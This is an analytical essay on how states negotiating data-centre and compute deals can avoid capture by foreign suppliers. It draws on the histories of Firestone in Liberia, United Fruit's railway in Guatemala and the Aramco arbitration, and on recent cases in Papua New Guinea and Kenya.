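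An amendment in the Liberian Legislature's acts of 1939–40 eased the loan terms. It set the interest rate at 5 per cent and excused Liberia from paying interest in cash in any year when its revenue and reserves fell below $525,000. If the 1926 contract had contained such a clause, the government could have kept paying its staff without defaulting.

Of the three tests of capture, Liberia failed the taxation test in 1926, when it exempted Firestone from almost all present and future taxes for 99 years. It failed the replacement test at the same time, because it would have had to borrow to buy Firestone out or finance another planter, and it needed the consent of Firestone's own finance company to borrow.

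The evidence on regulation is less clear. The government had promised to help Firestone find workers. In 1930 a League of Nations inquiry found that officials had forced people to work on the plantations, and the president resigned. Official Liberian figures indicate that more than 8,500 of Firestone's roughly 10,000 labourers had not come voluntarily. The legislature outlawed the recruitment system only in 1962, after Portugal complained to the International Labour Organization. But Liberian officials also profited from forced labour, so they may not have wanted to stop it.

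The 1932 default gave the government back some control over its budget but left the lease and tax exemption in place. The two sides amended the contract several times before signing a new one in 2008, reproduced in OpenLandContracts (2008).

### Chinese loans for government data centres

Several governments have borrowed from Chinese state banks to build their own data centres. Papua New Guinea borrowed $53 million from the Export-Import Bank of China for a national data centre in Port Moresby. Huawei built the centre, which opened in 2018. In August 2020 the Australian Financial Review reported that assessors funded by Australia had found outdated encryption there, and firewalls whose support had ended in 2016, two years before the opening. The government had also set aside too little money to run the centre, and it fell into disrepair.

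Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements. Australia was competing with China for influence in the Pacific, which is a reason to be careful with the security claims. The shortage of money for running costs is a separate problem, and it did not release Papua New Guinea from the loan.

A low-interest loan can outlast the equipment it buys. Repaying $53 million over 20 years at 2 per cent, which are common terms for subsidised Chinese lending, costs about $3.2 million a year. Servers and firewalls need replacing after five to seven years, so for most of the loan the state would be paying for equipment it no longer used as well as for the replacements.

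Gelpern, Horn, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *How China Lends*, examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 low- and middle-income countries, and compared them with loans Cameroon had taken from other lenders. Every Chinese contract signed after 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause, and some clauses barred the borrower from revealing that the debt existed.

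The lenders also tried to get repaid before other creditors. About 30 per cent of the contracts required the borrower to keep money in a bank account that the lender could draw on after a default. Close to three quarters required the borrower to keep the loan out of joint restructuring by the Paris Club, a group of mainly Western creditor governments. Many let the lender demand immediate repayment after a large change in the borrower's laws or policies.

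*How China Collateralizes* (2025), a follow-up by Gelpern and another team, traced about $418 billion of collateralized Chinese loans to borrowers in 57 countries. The collateral was typically cash in bank accounts, often in China, and the cash often came from commodity exports unrelated to the project being financed. A government that borrows for a data centre could therefore be pledging its oil or copper income.

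A modern lender gets protection from a bank account similar to what Firestone got from an adviser who had to live in Monrovia and inspect the customs houses. The bank account involves far less visible interference. Lenders understandably want collateral because they lend to governments with weak credit that commercial banks often avoid, and collateral makes the loan possible or cheaper. Commercial banks also ask for collateral and confidentiality, but the Chinese contracts in the 2021 sample went further. The sample includes only contracts that became public, so the most secret ones are missing.

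Secrecy is probably the most damaging of these terms for a government. Parliament cannot evaluate a debt it does not know about, and other lenders may charge more because they suspect hidden obligations.

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

In Kenya the supplier asked for a promise to buy instead of offering a loan. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced a $1 billion package for the country. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would run on geothermal power and host Microsoft's Azure cloud. G42 said it would arrange the initial $1 billion for the whole package, which also included staff training, internet cables and AI models in Swahili and English.

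The parties signed only a letter of intent. The cloud service was to open within 24 months of the final agreements. Kenya promised a "cloud-first" policy that would encourage ministries and state companies to move their data and computing to the cloud. The promise gave the companies reason to expect government business but did not commit Kenya to buying any set amount.

Microsoft and G42 later asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Kenya could not guarantee the level they requested, and the talks broke down. Nobody has published the amount. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state's investment agency, said G42 had sought guarantees for the full scale-up of the project. He objected that this would have made taxpayers "de facto liability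 bearers in a private sector investment", according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

The finance ministry had already been cautious. It did not approve a concept note that the technology ministry sent in 2025 to get funding for the project, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). By August 2025 both sides knew the site would miss its May 2026 opening target.

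Ruto gave a different explanation in public, saying that one data centre needed 1,000 megawatts and that Kenya would have to shut off half the country to supply it. But 1,000 megawatts was the long-term plan. The first phase needed about 100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya*. Kenya has roughly 3,000 megawatts of installed capacity, so the full project would have taken a third of it and the first phase about 3 per cent.

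Even the first phase might have been hard to supply. Okoth put peak demand at 2,400 megawatts, which would leave room for 100 more. Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, gives a peak above 3,000 and quotes Ruto as saying that Kenya was cutting power to some users between 5 and 10 p.m. A data centre needs power at those hours too. If the two sides had agreed only on the first phase, with a power reservation that grew in stages, they could have left the problem of the other 900 megawatts for later, though they would still have had the payment dispute to settle.

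If Okoth is right that the guarantee covered the full scale-up, Kenya would have promised to pay for computing that its grid could not yet power, and the two disputes would have made each other worse. Ruto also had a political reason to stress electricity, because he was seeking support for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure and faced an election in 2027.

Officials denied that the project was dead. John Tanui, the senior civil servant responsible for technology, said the scale "still requires some structuring" (Tolomia, 2026, *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling over a government payment dispute*). Kenya was also discussing a smaller 60-megawatt facility with the local developer EcoCloud. The government's technology envoy also denied that the Microsoft project was dead (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo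 clarifies*).

By August, however, Africa Confidential was calling the project suspended. In September Microsoft appointed a government relations specialist to lead its East African business, and Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called the data centre the company's most stalled African project. In October Microsoft was reportedly closing engineering operations at its Nairobi development centre, according to iAfrica's *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026). Under the 2024 announcement, developers from that centre, which then employed 500 people, were to mentor Kenyan start-ups.

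Kenya lost time and some reputation by refusing, but it owes nothing for capacity it does not use.

### Why a supplier wants an anchor customer

An anchor customer is a large buyer whose long contract makes it possible to finance the rest of a project. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* gives two reasons why the companies asked Kenya's government to commit to buying computing capacity. Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough to justify a $1 billion site, and lenders increasingly want guaranteed revenue for projects in countries they consider risky. Large cloud companies do not usually ask host governments for such a commitment. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where private demand is larger.

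The request is reasonable up to a point. A data centre has to run from its first day, while customers may take years to arrive, and the chips lose value in the meantime. In a small economy, the government is often the largest potential customer, and it can influence demand by choosing where to store its data. If ministries have said they will move to the cloud, a supplier can fairly ask them to commit to part of that demand.

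But a guarantee also removes a useful check, because a company that builds without one must believe that customers will come. If a company will build only with a guarantee, the state may be taking on a risk that better-informed investors have refused.

### What a guarantee costs when the price falls

A long guarantee is risky because the price of computing can change a great deal during the contract. Newer chips usually do the same work more cheaply, which pulls down the rent on old ones. The following example uses round, illustrative assumptions:

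- The state promises to rent 1,000 AI chips for every hour of five years at $5 an hour. This comes to $43.8 million a year, or $219 million in total.
- Ministries use only half of the hours.
- The market price also starts at $5. It then falls by 25 per cent a year, stays the same or rises by 10 per cent a year.
- Where the contract allows resale, the state sells its unused hours for 20 per cent less than the market price.

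| What the state signs | Five-year cost if the price falls | If it stays the same | If it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, buying hours as needed | $67 million | $110 million | $134 million |
| Guarantee for all hours at $5 | $219 million | $219 million | $219 million |
| The same, with a right to resell | $166 million | $131 million | $112 million |
| The same without resale, but with the price reset each year to the market, never above $5 | $134 million | $219 million | $219 million |
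| Guarantee for half the hours at $5 | $110 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| Guarantee for half the hours, with the yearly reset | $67 million | $110 million | $110 million |

If the price falls, the full guarantee costs $152 million more than buying hours as needed. Of this, $110 million pays for hours that nobody uses and $43 million comes from paying the old, higher price, so a negotiator should work on the quantity first. A guarantee for half the hours is much less risky, and it saves the state $24 million if the price rises.

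Rental prices do not always fall quickly. Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in 2022, and in May 2026 it still rented for an average of $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa, according to figures from the price-tracking firm Signwl in allAfrica. For 1,000 chips, the difference would be $55 million a year, though large customers usually pay less than such prices. The contract therefore has to specify which price the yearly reset follows.

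The guarantee's currency also matters. If the guarantee is in dollars and the local currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the bill rises by a quarter in local currency.

The supplier's benefit can be much smaller than the state's liability. In Lokshin's model, expensive local borrowing adds $0.29 an hour to the cost of a chip. A guarantee that removed all of that would save the operator about $2.5 million a year on 1,000 chips, while the state would be promising $43.8 million. A host that only wants to make financing cheaper could pay part of the interest instead, but that would not satisfy a company whose main worry is a lack of customers.

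### Safer terms

When a government does decide to guarantee purchases, several terms can limit the damage.

- A cap sets the most the state can owe, per year and over the whole contract, in its own currency if possible. What ministries already spend on computing is a sensible starting point, with increases only as their use grows.
- A price reset moves the guaranteed price with the market. The supplier's lenders will want a floor. In the example, a floor of $3 an hour on the smaller guarantee with a yearly reset would raise its cost in the falling market from $67 million to $78 million, which is a modest price for getting the project financed.
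- A resale right lets the state recover money from unused hours. Ministries have no sales staff, so it is better to make the supplier sell the spare hours and deduct the proceeds from the state's bill. Export licences may restrict who can use the chips, and the contract should say whether those restrictions reduce what the state owes.
- Payment should start only once the capacity works and has passed an independent test, and should stop during long outages. Papua New Guinea would have been better protected if its loan had paid out in stages after such tests.
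- A revenue clause can postpone payments when the state's income falls below a set level, as Liberia's later loan terms did.

Microsoft, G42 and Kenya could still try a version of this. The Next Web suggests a shorter contract, a smaller first phase or another source of finance. G42 could also pay for most of a smaller site, with Microsoft as its tenant.

Parliamentary approval is a safeguard only if members can refuse. Liberia's legislature voted on Firestone's loan after approving the draft concession, under American pressure, and with a senator on the company's payroll. In March 1926 Firestone's side was also arguing that a minister's signature in New York had already bound the country. By the US State Department's own account, its officials replied that Liberia's president could still use his discretion.

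A government can avoid these problems by stating in the letter of intent that nothing signed before the vote binds the treasury. Members should see the full text, an estimate of the cost if nobody uses the capacity, and a list of anyone in public office whom the company pays. They should also vote on the guarantee separately, so that they can approve the data centre without it.

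## Keeping the infrastructure usable without the company

A host state can collect its taxes and refuse a bad guarantee but still depend on a company that controls the only route to the state's customers. United Fruit had that control in Guatemala for about half a century, through a railway it did not formally own.

### How United Fruit gained the railway and the pier

Guatemala first tried to build its own railway from the capital to the Atlantic. *Registro de una colección arqueológico-industrial en Guatemala* (Bailey, Putzeys and Larios, 2001) describes how President Justo Rufino Barrios announced in 1883 that everyone earning at least eight pesos a month would have to buy a 40-peso share in the railway. By early 1885 the track was four miles long. The government then spent the railway money preparing for war, and politicians who fled the country took the rest. Later governments had built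 about two thirds of the line by 1898.

In 1904 the American railway builder Minor Keith offered to finish Guatemala's railway from the Atlantic to the capital. He had once controlled United Fruit and had sold most of his shares to pay for the railway. The government gave his company the finished track, the rolling stock, the warehouses, the pier at Puerto Barrios, more than a mile of beach on either side of the pier, and 170,000 acres of farmland that the company could choose. After 99 years Guatemala could buy the last third of the line at a price set by arbitrators. Trains from the Atlantic reached the capital in January 1908.

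Keith's company, later called International Railways of Central America (IRCA), made its own agreement with United Fruit in 1904. According to the New York appeal court's 1959 ruling in *Ripley v. International Railways of Central America*, United Fruit received 50,000 acres and promised to plant about 5,000 of them with bananas. IRCA promised not to encourage any competitor, to reserve certain privileges for United Fruit, and to report in detail on every other shipper's bananas.

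In 1912 IRCA took over the railway to the Pacific. Guatemala's only deep-water ports were on the Atlantic side, so export bananas from either coast left through Puerto Barrios. United Fruit's steamships, the Great White Fleet, carried them north, along with passengers and other cargo.

United Fruit gained control of IRCA in stages, according to *International Rys. of Cent. Amer. v. United Brands Co* (S.D.N.Y. 1973). In 1928 a syndicate that included United Fruit bought Keith's shares, which made United Fruit the largest shareholder. In 1933 it obtained a freight rate slightly above half of what its competitors paid. In 1936 its subsidiary bought another 185,000 shares, which raised United Fruit's stake to 42.67 per cent of the votes. Many other shareholders did not vote, so from 1938 United Fruit's shares were a majority of those voted at every election of directors.

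### Why the route mattered more than the land

According to Time, United Fruit had 16,000 acres of bananas in Guatemala in 1936. Another grower could find good land but had to send the fruit to the pier on IRCA's trains before it spoiled. From 1936, United Fruit's trains had priority over everything except passenger trains. United Fruit paid $60 per carload of bananas, rising to $75 from 1948 and $90 by the end of 1952, while other shippers paid $130.

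An average car held 291 stems, so a competitor paid about 45 cents to move a stem, while United Fruit paid 21 cents and later 31. At the 21-cent rate, a competitor would have had to grow bananas for 24 cents a stem less than United Fruit to match its cost at the pier. If the government had taken United Fruit's land and given it to local farmers, they would have paid the same 45 cents.

The 1904 concession capped freight charges on bananas at 20 cents a stem. The cap did not require IRCA to charge everyone the same, and the New York court held that it covered only the line between Puerto Barrios and the capital. United Fruit still cited the cap in its defence, arguing in 1955 that IRCA could not legally charge it more. Guatemala's government, the only party with a direct interest in enforcing the cap, had not complained.

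United Fruit's better argument was that the low rate was part of a larger bargain. It had brought the railway cash, locomotives, 300 banana cars and steady traffic. It had also held a concession for ports on both coasts since 1927, and had promised not to build a rival port for 20 years. Time reported the promise as real protection for IRCA. The railway's profit had risen from $104,000 in 1934 to $442,000 in 1935 as more bananas crossed the country. The court found that the promise was worth nothing because United Fruit had already rejected a Pacific port as uneconomic. It also found that United Fruit's subsidiary had bought the trains partly to hide the real rate from other shippers.

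This came out because some of IRCA's minority shareholders sued in New York in February 1949. In 1957 a referee awarded the railway $4.5 million, and in 1960 New York's highest court upheld both the award and a rate of $130 a car for United Fruit. The money went to IRCA, so the growers who had been paying $130 all along received nothing.

### A road, a port and an antitrust decree

President Jacobo Arbenz, who took office in 1951, decided to give shippers another way to the sea. Miguel Coronado's *Política, vías de comunicación y desarrollo social de Guatemala* describes the plan to end IRCA's monopoly by building a highway beside the railway and a state port at Santo Tomás, near Puerto Barrios.

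Work on the road began on 2 July 1951 with sixty soldiers, four tractors and a few trucks, because American firms would not sell the government machinery. More equipment arrived in 1952 through local dealers. Foreign banks would not lend either, so the state paid from its own budget. In May 1953 it allotted 21 million quetzales (then worth $21 million), or 29 per cent of the national budget, to public works, mainly the port and the road.

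The government that took over after the 1954 coup reported in a bulletin that only 20 per cent of the road was complete when Arbenz fell. Miguel Coronado suspects that the bulletin was meant to discredit him and estimates that more than half was complete. Miguel Coronado's list of the road's sections supports the higher estimate for the earthworks, but more than 60 bridges and most of the paving were still missing. The new governments kept building with private contractors. The port opened in 1955 and the road was finished in 1959.

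Coffee growers could then choose how to ship their crop. In a thesis on Guatemalan coffee, Biechler found that trucks and trains carried it to four ports. Puerto Barrios still handled the most coffee, and the new Atlantic port came second.

Meanwhile, on 2 July 1954, the United States government had sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. On 4 February 1958 the company agreed to a decree without admitting anything. The decree required it to sell its IRCA shares by the end of June 1966 and set up a competitor able to import about 9 million stems a year, roughly 35 per cent of its own 1957 imports, as Time reported. Its president, Kenneth Redmond, said that nothing in the decree materially affected its operations abroad.

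United Fruit sold nearly all the shares in January 1962. The *Modified Final Judgment*, issued in 1978 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, still barred the company from any deal under which a railway or shipping line would deny competitors proportionately equal terms for bananas bound for the United States.

The road probably did more for Guatemala than the decree. It opened before the shares changed hands and served growers of every crop, and the government could decide to build it without waiting for prosecutors in Washington.

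The New York judgment did not save the railway. From 1961 United Fruit sold or leased out its plantations on the Pacific side, and by the end of 1964 nobody was growing bananas there. IRCA sued, calling this a reprisal for the judgment. It had lost its largest customer just as trucks began to compete with it, and the state took over the railway in December 1968. Regular trains stopped in 1996. A host that frees its infrastructure from one company also needs enough other users to pay for it.

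### Seven layers of a data centre

A data centre has several equivalents of the railway and the pier, often with different owners. The table covers a common arrangement in which a foreign cloud company runs the site with foreign chips.

| Layer | Who can stop it | How fast | What the host could still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The grid company or the host government, or the operator if it owns the power plant | Seconds, although backup generators may last a day or two | Everything, if the host controls the supply |
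| Network links | Cable owners, telecom carriers and the states where cables land | Minutes | Services for users at home, if logins work without a foreign connection |
| Chip firmware and spares | The makers of the chips and servers | Months or years | Everything at first, then less as parts fail |
| Cloud management software | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Perhaps the jobs already running, then whatever the host can reinstall |
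| User accounts | The cloud company | Minutes | Machines that nobody can log in to |
| Encryption keys | Whoever holds them | Minutes | Only work that does not need the locked data |
| Model access | The model's developer, or the cloud company that resells it | Minutes | Any other model already stored on site |

The host is usually strongest at the first layer, power supply. It can threaten to cut the power in negotiations, but doing so would only punish the company. It wouldn't keep services running for a hospital that needs its records.

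If a chip or server maker stops supporting a site, the machines usually keep working, but without security fixes or replacement parts. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 77 per cent would still work after five years, when the chips would be due for replacement anyway. A failed cooling pump or network switch could shut down a whole data hall much sooner, so a host state should ask for a stock of those parts on site.

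With some cloud management software, running jobs continue when the site loses contact with the company's headquarters, but nobody can start new ones. This helps if a cable breaks, but it is little help if the company deliberately shuts the customer out, because the company can also stop the running jobs. Engineers with physical access and the administrator passwords could replace the software with an open-source alternative, but doing this for the first time in an emergency could take weeks or months.

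The layers also depend on one another. A ministry that holds its own encryption keys and a local copy of a model can still lose its service because the login system runs from another country. Hosts should start with the layers that a supplier can stop within minutes, such as account access, because they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. A shortage of spare parts is less urgent because it leaves time to find another source.

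### Who operates the world's data centres

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a foreign company runs a country's data centres. They searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024 by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country. When it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded who built, paid for and operated each project.

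They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud service, but not if it only sold the hardware or lent money. Few projects disclose their computing capacity, so they used investment as a stand-in for it.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
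|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they are the large ones. Richardson and colleagues conclude that projects operated by foreign companies account for about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure includes Chinese companies' sites in China, which are domestic. Without them, the foreign share is about 49 per cent and the domestic share about 15 per cent.

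The unidentified operators matter more, because the American share could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of them is American, to 84 per cent, if all of them are. Some are unidentified because planned projects often have no announced operator yet. Among investments with a known operator, American companies account for about 75 per cent.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the American government could claim legal authority over 76 per cent of the world's compute. They add the 54 per cent located in the United States (an outside estimate) to 48 per cent of the rest. This assumes that their sample represents the world outside the United States, although Chinese projects are under-reported. They stress that a legal claim is different from control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

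The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest sovereign AI announcements. The conference version published in July 2026 gives the same 48 per cent. A supplier can also cut off layers other than the operator, such as chips. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed chips, including projects that local companies run.

### Two disputes over lost accounts

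In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it had paid for its licences and that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension and said it was talking to the European Commission about keeping them running.

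In the other case, the United States imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true if the court kept its service while Khan lost his, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect him. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

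Both stops blocked user accounts, so the location of the servers would have made little difference. Washington's 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos worked in the same way, but blocked access to the model.

A company in Microsoft's position may face heavy penalties for serving a sanctioned customer and much smaller ones for cutting off a customer too soon, so when the law is unclear it will tend to suspend first. A contract can't override sanctions law, but it can require the company to give as much notice as the law allows, suspend only the named person or service, apply at once for any official permission to continue, and hand over the customer's data in a usable form. Nayara's week without email would have been less disruptive with a recent copy of its mailboxes on another system.

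### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards available to a host protect different layers, and none covers all of them.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-use rules | Other firms' access to the substation, cables and spare capacity | A stop that affects all users at once | A regulator, and less appeal to a company that wants the site to itself |
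| Step-in rights, which let the host take over a site that has stopped working | The building, power and machines | Software and models licensed from abroad | A trained crew, and perhaps dearer loans |
| A local operator | Daily running and the passwords | Updates and new parts from the foreign supplier | Another company's margin, and often later access to new features |
| Keys the host holds | The secrecy of stored data | The service itself | Specialist staff, and lost data if they lose the keys |
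| A second supplier | Service when one company fails or leaves | An order from a home state that both suppliers share | Duplicate systems, and smaller discounts |
| Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download | A working model that nobody can withdraw | The chips and accounts it runs on | Staff to run it, and a model that ages |

Shared-use rules for data centres are the equivalent of the equal terms that the American court imposed on United Fruit. IRCA's history suggests that publishing a price list is not enough, since the favoured customer can still get a discount through free equipment or a side agreement. A regulator should therefore be able to see the contracts and compare what each customer pays in total. The rules should also stop the operator from passing on information about other customers' usage, as IRCA did with its reports on rival shippers. This matters because a cloud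 company that sells its own AI services may be competing with the local firms that rent its machines.

The usefulness of step-in rights depends on what the host receives when it takes over. Guatemala got track, locomotives and freight cars that its own crews could operate. A data centre's new crew would need the administrator passwords, drawings, spare parts, software licences that continue after the company leaves, and the right to hire the existing technicians. Investors worry that a government might invent a breach to take a profitable site. To guard against this, an independent engineer could decide whether service has stopped, and the host could pay for using the site and return it once the company is ready to resume.

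A local operator can shield a site from a foreign company's commercial decisions. In France, for example, Orange and Capgemini set up a joint company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's cloud software. Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates, so it can keep running for some time after a break with Microsoft, but not indefinitely. For a small country, the harder problem may be finding a firm with enough engineers. A government could begin by requiring the foreign operator to train a local partner and hand over one function at a time, starting with the passwords.

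Encryption keys held by the host protect against a supplier that reads stored data or hands it to its home government. They may not protect data during processing, because most software has to decrypt data to use it. They also don't stop the supplier from closing the account, which would cut the host off from its files. Keeping an encrypted copy of essential files in another company's building solves that problem for the price of the storage.

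A second supplier is the closest equivalent of Guatemala's road. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Using suppliers from both powers may create security and diplomatic problems, and it splits a small market between two companies that each want a high volume of business. Most small hosts could get much of the benefit by moving only their essential services to a second supplier, and they can identify those services in advance.

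Armenia's planned site works out at $80,000 per chip, including the building, so a reserve of 200 chips would cost $16 million at that price. With the same cost split, equipment lives and 10 per cent return as the earlier 100-megawatt example, that comes to about $3.8 million a year. Electricity would add about $0.2 million, and ten engineers at $60,000 each another $0.6 million, for a total of about $4.6 million a year.

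If one copy of a large open-weight model needs 16 chips, the reserve could run 12 copies, or fewer alongside other essential work. That could keep tax collection, hospital records and some AI services going while the government looks for another supplier, though it would not replace a large campus. The total cost is less than half of 1 per cent of what the 100-megawatt site's customers pay in a normal year. A host could ask the company to provide the reserve in return for a grid connection. The reserve should have its own logins and power line, and the state should own it outright.

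Any of these safeguards can fail because of a small dependency nobody noticed, such as a licence check that contacts a server abroad. The easiest way to find these dependencies is to disconnect the essential services from the foreign supplier for one day each year, at an agreed time, and record what stops working. The contract should oblige the company to cooperate and to fix any failures its own systems caused.

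## Choosing the governing law, the court and the power to change the rules

A yearly disconnection test is of little use if the company can refuse to take part and the host has nowhere to enforce it. The contract has to name its governing law and the court that hears disputes. It also has to settle how far the state may still change its own laws, which is usually harder to negotiate.

Investors tend to ask for a stabilisation clause and for arbitration. A stabilisation clause shields the investor from later changes in tax or law, either by freezing the rules or by making the state pay for the effects of changing them. Arbitration moves disputes from the host state's courts to a private tribunal, where each side normally picks one of the three members. The winner can ask courts in most countries to enforce the award against the loser's commercial property there.

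### Why investors want outside judges

Unlike a company, a state that breaks a contract can change the law to excuse itself, and its own judges may then hear the complaint.

Edwards's formula for the return an investor needs in a risky country can be used to estimate how much an outside tribunal is worth to the host. Suppose a safe investment returns 10 per cent and the yearly chance of seizure is 5 per cent. An investor who expects to recover half the asset's value after a seizure needs a return of 12.8 per cent. If an outside tribunal raises the expected recovery to 90 per cent, the investor needs only 10.6 per cent. On a $1 billion data centre, the difference is about $23 million a year, which the host could take in tax. A host whose courts investors already trust would gain much less.

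Before arbitration became common, companies often turned to their own governments for help. *Towards a Greater Depoliticization of Investment Disputes* (Shihata, 1986) gives the example of a Swiss-French bank that lent Mexico a nominal 75 million francs, of which Mexico received less than 4 million. France used the unpaid debt as one of its reasons for invading in 1861. Shihata ran the World Bank's arbitration centre (ICSID), so he had a stake in arbitration, but the history supports him.

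Carlos Calvo, an Argentine diplomat and legal writer, answered such interventions differently. Under the Calvo doctrine, foreigners have the same rights as citizens and no more. They must take their disputes to the host's courts under the host's law, and their governments may not intervene. Latin American states wrote the doctrine into constitutions and into contracts, where a "Calvo clause" made the company give up its government's diplomatic protection. In 1926 a commission set up by the United States and Mexico held that a company could make this promise but could not give away rights that belonged to its government, so its home state could still enter the dispute.

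The doctrine is appealing because it holds foreign investors to the same rules as local businesses, which cannot take the tax office to a tribunal abroad. But it works only if local courts will rule against their own government, and foreign investors can seldom tell in advance whether they will.

### Saudi Arabia's tanker contract

In January 1954 Saudi Arabia signed a contract with the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis. His new company would build up a Saudi tanker fleet and have priority in carrying the country's oil for 30 years. Hart (1954), *Memorandum of Conversation*, is an American official's record of Onassis's account. Onassis said that many countries had learned in the war how much they depended on a few shipping nations. He also said that he had suggested taking only a fixed share of the oil, but the Saudi negotiators had refused. By then he needed to calm the oil companies, so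 he had reason to present himself as reluctant.

The king ratified the contract by royal decree, and the government ordered Aramco to comply. *The Ambassador in Saudi Arabia (Wadsworth) to the Department of State* (Wadsworth, 1954) sets out the protest the American ambassador drafted. He argued that the contract breached Aramco's concession, and warned that Onassis's rates were well above the market's and that buyers would get their oil elsewhere. He had no objection to a Saudi fleet that competed for cargoes.

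In February 1955 the government and Aramco agreed to let three arbitrators decide. *ARAMCO-Award* (Sauser-Hall, Hassan and Habachy, 1963) sets out their reasoning. The case depended on Article 1 of the 1933 concession, which gave the company the exclusive right to "transport, deal with, carry away and export" its oil but did not mention ships.

The government argued that "transport" meant moving oil inside the country because it came before "export" in the list. Aramco had never owned or chartered a tanker and had nearly always left shipping to its buyers. The government said that if the text was unclear, the arbitrators should read it in the state's favour, because a state does not give up sovereign powers by implication and because the company's experts had prepared the draft.

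The arbitrators rejected all of this. The contract excluded aeroplanes by name but did not mention ships, so ships were not excluded. Aramco alone could carry its oil through Saudi waters, and if it had no right to go further, nobody could have exported anything. Both sides had known in 1933 that almost all the oil would go abroad, and the right to "deal with" it included arranging its delivery. The arbitrators saw no reason to favour the state, whose officials had negotiated for months, and noted that Islamic law treats a ruler's contracts like anyone else's.

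The government also argued that the royal decree had made the Onassis contract part of Saudi law. The arbitrators replied that the king had ratified Aramco's concession in the same way, so the two contracts had equal rank, and a state could not give a second company what it had already given the first.

The August 1958 award ended Onassis's right to carry Saudi oil, and his Saudi company did not last long afterwards (Baamir and Bantekas, 2009). Their paper, *Saudi Law as Lex Arbitri*, traces Saudi distrust of arbitration to this case and others in the region, in which some arbitrators set Islamic law aside as too undeveloped for business disputes. In 1963 the Saudi cabinet barred government bodies from arbitration. The ban lasted nearly 56 years, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating with Saudi Governmental Bodies*.

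Saudi Arabia lost the case but was not captured, since it later took control of Aramco in what *Aramco*, a history of the concession, calls an orderly transfer. Still, it had lost a power its officials probably did not know they were giving away in 1933, when the country had no oil to ship.

A compute deal can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a ministry grants a cloud company the exclusive right to "host, process and distribute" public data. Five years later, it hires a second supplier for its hospital records in case it loses the first. The cloud company could then challenge the second contract using the reasoning of the Aramco award almost word for word. The original contract should therefore list the services the company may keep others out of, give each an end date and reserve everything else to the state. It should also say which language prevails. The 1933 concession used the word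 "exclusive" in its English text and a word meaning "absolute" in its Arabic text, and neither text fully prevailed.

### The UN's 1962 resolution

Four years after the Aramco award, the UN General Assembly adopted *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962) by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The UN had come to treat control over resources as part of a people's right to govern itself. The resolution allows a state to nationalise property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but the state must pay "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law.

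*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* gave newly independent states less than the Calvo doctrine would have. It also tells states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they have freely made. A 1974 UN charter came closer to the doctrine, because it left disputes over compensation to the host's law and courts unless the states involved agreed otherwise. It passed with 120 votes, but the United States and five West European countries voted against it.

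The resolution left open what happens when a state has promised in a contract not to nationalise.

### Kuwait's takeover of Aminoil

In 1948, Aminoil, a small American company, received a 60-year concession in the zone between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Article 17 barred the ruler of Kuwait from annulling the contract by legislation or any other act, and neither side could change it alone. In 1961, when Kuwait became independent of Britain, the two sides kept that clause and added another requiring the company to consult the ruler about fair changes if governments in the Middle East generally came to receive better terms.

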